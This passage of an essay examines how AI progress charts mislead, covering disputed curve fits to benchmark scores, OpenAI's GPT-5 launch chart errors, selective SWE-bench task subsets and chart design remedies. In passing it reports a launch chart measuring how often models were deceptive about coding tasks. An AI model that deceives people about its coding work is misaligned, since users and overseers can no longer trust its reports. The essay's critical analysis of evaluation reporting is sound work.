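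The essay also finds that the curves fit badly or have too little data. GDPval had only five data points, and almost any smooth curve that bends upwards would fit them. On GPQA Diamond, the curve was above the scores of the eight latest models, whereas a good fit should have points on both sides. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in between. The oldest of the seven models on Pencil Puzzle Bench scored zero, which an exponential curve can't reach, and Mollick seems to have left that model out of the fit.

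Mollick had already qualified the claim in a post on X, which put an asterisk on "exponential" and explained that the improvement was technically logistic, meaning an S-curve. The critic complains that the article never mentions this. But Mollick did write in the article that the gains showed few signs of slowing "at least until they reach the top possible score on the test", which is much the same qualification in plain words, though it would be easy to miss beside four steep curves.

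The critic is right that an exponential is the wrong curve for a percentage. But the essay goes on to argue that the charts are evidence against exponential improvement in AI, which doesn't follow. If a score y follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, then

y / (1 − y) = e^(k(t − m))

The left-hand side is the odds of success, and the right-hand side is an exponential. So when a score levels off in this way, the odds keep growing exponentially.

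GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.2 Thinking. The odds that a judge would rate the AI's work at least as highly as the expert's doubled, from 2.4 to 4.9. The critic saw a sign of slowing down because the 12-point gain was the smallest between models on Mollick's chart. We can't tell from the data whether points or odds are the better measure of ability.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* takes this further, calling the ECI's straight line and the steep curve of time horizons "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". Both sides of the Mollick dispute accept that scores rose a lot on four very different tests, and readers can rely on that without deciding which curve is right.

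### Errors in launch charts

OpenAI's presentation of GPT-5 in August 2025 included some of the best-known chart errors in AI. One chart showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, o3 69.1% and GPT-4o 30.8%, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that a bar for 52.8% was also taller than o3's bar for 69.1%.

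These were drawing errors that no choice of axis could have produced, since linear, log and cut-off axes all place larger numbers higher. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* noted that the chart gave the impression of total dominance by GPT-5, although it was less than six points ahead of o3.

Another chart, which showed how often models were deceptive about coding tasks, mislabelled GPT-5's rate as 50%. It gave o3 a rate of 47.4%, but o3's bar was about three times as tall as GPT-5's. OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5%, which matches the bar. The wrong label had made GPT-5 look more deceptive than it was, but Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reported that the graphs had made the model look better at avoiding deception.

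OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the charts a "mega chart screwup". According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, he blamed mistakes by tired staff working late and said the charts in the accompanying blog post were accurate. The explanation is plausible, since a company trying to mislead people would be unlikely to triple its own model's reported deception rate. PC Gamer also thought incompetence more likely than conspiracy, but criticised OpenAI for leaving the original video on YouTube.

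A shortened axis can mislead even when every bar is drawn correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. On a chart whose axis started at 74%, GPT-5's bar would be 1.8 times as tall as Claude's. A reader could notice the shortened axis by checking its numbers.

Checking a chart's axis wouldn't reveal a selective comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) notes that the company used only the 477 of the 500 tasks that it had checked on its own systems. PC Gamer reports that some observers, including Elon Musk, questioned whether OpenAI had left out inconvenient tasks to beat Claude.

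The missing tasks could have put Claude ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 successes. It would have scored 71.5% on the full set if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.1% if it had solved them all. To match Claude's 74.5%, it would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23. The published figures therefore don't show which model was better, and GPT-5's lead was only 0.4 percentage points.

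Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes leaving out tasks as fairly common among developers, because some tasks don't run reliably on their systems, so the practice isn't evidence of cheating. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it moved to all 500, and Epoch AI uses 484. OpenAI's comparison of its own models was fair in this respect because it tested them all on the same 477 tasks. OpenAI has since recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

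### Which design choices help?

The easiest improvement is to write the full unit on the axis. A label such as "time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time" addresses all three common misreadings of METR's chart, though it is longer than "hours" and slower to read. METR already defines the measure just above its chart, yet people still misread it, so the definition should probably be part of the image, where a screenshot will include it. Ryan and Evers found that a short video about log charts reduced the effect of the axis on people's judgements, so some explanation probably helps. But they didn't test labels, and the argument for longer ones is mostly expert opinion.

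Showing the same data on both linear and log scales is meant to stop readers from mistaking the shape of one curve for the shape of progress. This idea has better support from the experiments on COVID-19 charts, which found that people made different errors with different axes. However, each participant saw only one kind of axis, so the experiments didn't test whether people understand a pair of charts better. Two panels also take up twice the space, and readers may think they show different data. A button that switches between the scales avoids these problems, but a screenshot will capture only one scale. For benchmark scores close to 100%, a panel of error rates would be more useful than a log version of the scores.

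Error bars discourage readers from treating a small lead as a real one, but they add clutter, especially with dozens of models. They can also make readers too cautious. Errors in METR's horizon estimates tend to go in the same direction across models, so two models may differ more clearly than their overlapping bars suggest. The bars also can't show how well METR's tasks represent ordinary work. There are strong statistical reasons to publish the intervals, but the axis experiments don't show whether readers of AI charts would interpret them correctly.

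The diagnostic plots that Nguyen and Fithian recommend help specialists check the measure, but they would probably confuse someone who is still learning what a time horizon is. An appendix is a good place for them, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues puts its time-horizon diagnostics in one.

A visible break in a chart where the test changes stops readers from mistaking a new set of tasks for a change in the pace of progress. When METR moved to its 228-task set, *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It presented the faster estimates as the main news, although some of the increase came from the new tasks.

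However, a broken line makes the long-term trend harder to see. Chart makers can reduce this problem by testing some models on both versions of the tasks and plotting both results, but this is expensive. METR's estimates for 14 models would allow such a plot. They are also unusually good evidence that the break is needed, because they show that changing the tasks alone can alter the trend. It is less certain whether readers would notice the break.

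Separate panels for inputs and results make it harder to confuse a larger budget with a better model. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, o3 cost $0.40 per attempt and GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 at its highest setting, about 20 times as much. Mollick's chart of scores doesn't show this difference, but a panel of costs beneath it would. A single chart with two vertical axes would save space, but the designer could make the lines meet, cross or move together just by changing either axis's range.

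Even with separate panels, readers may assume the extra spending caused the higher scores. Mollick's critic suspects it mostly did, but the figures can't establish this, because o1 cost twice as much as o3 and was still among the weak performers. Ord recommends comparing models at the same cost, which is a better test. The argument for separate panels comes from experts who want developers to report resources as well as results, not from experiments on readers.

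Sample outputs help when a score means little to the reader. Few people know what four extra points on the ECI look like, but anyone can compare two pictures. For years, Mollick has asked image models to draw an otter using wifi on a plane, and the results from 2022 to 2025 make the improvement obvious. But they can't show how fast the models improved. As one critic points out, a series of pictures with linear improvement might look no different from one with exponential improvement.

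Samples are also easy to cherry-pick, and an impressive picture is weak evidence about other skills. Mollick acknowledges that video models don't necessarily indicate what useful AI agents can do. It helps to use the same prompt each time and show the first result, as Mollick did with a video about the otters, and to include typical failures. This advice also rests on expert opinion. Samples work best beside a chart, because they can help readers understand what the scores mean, and the chart shows how typical the samples are.
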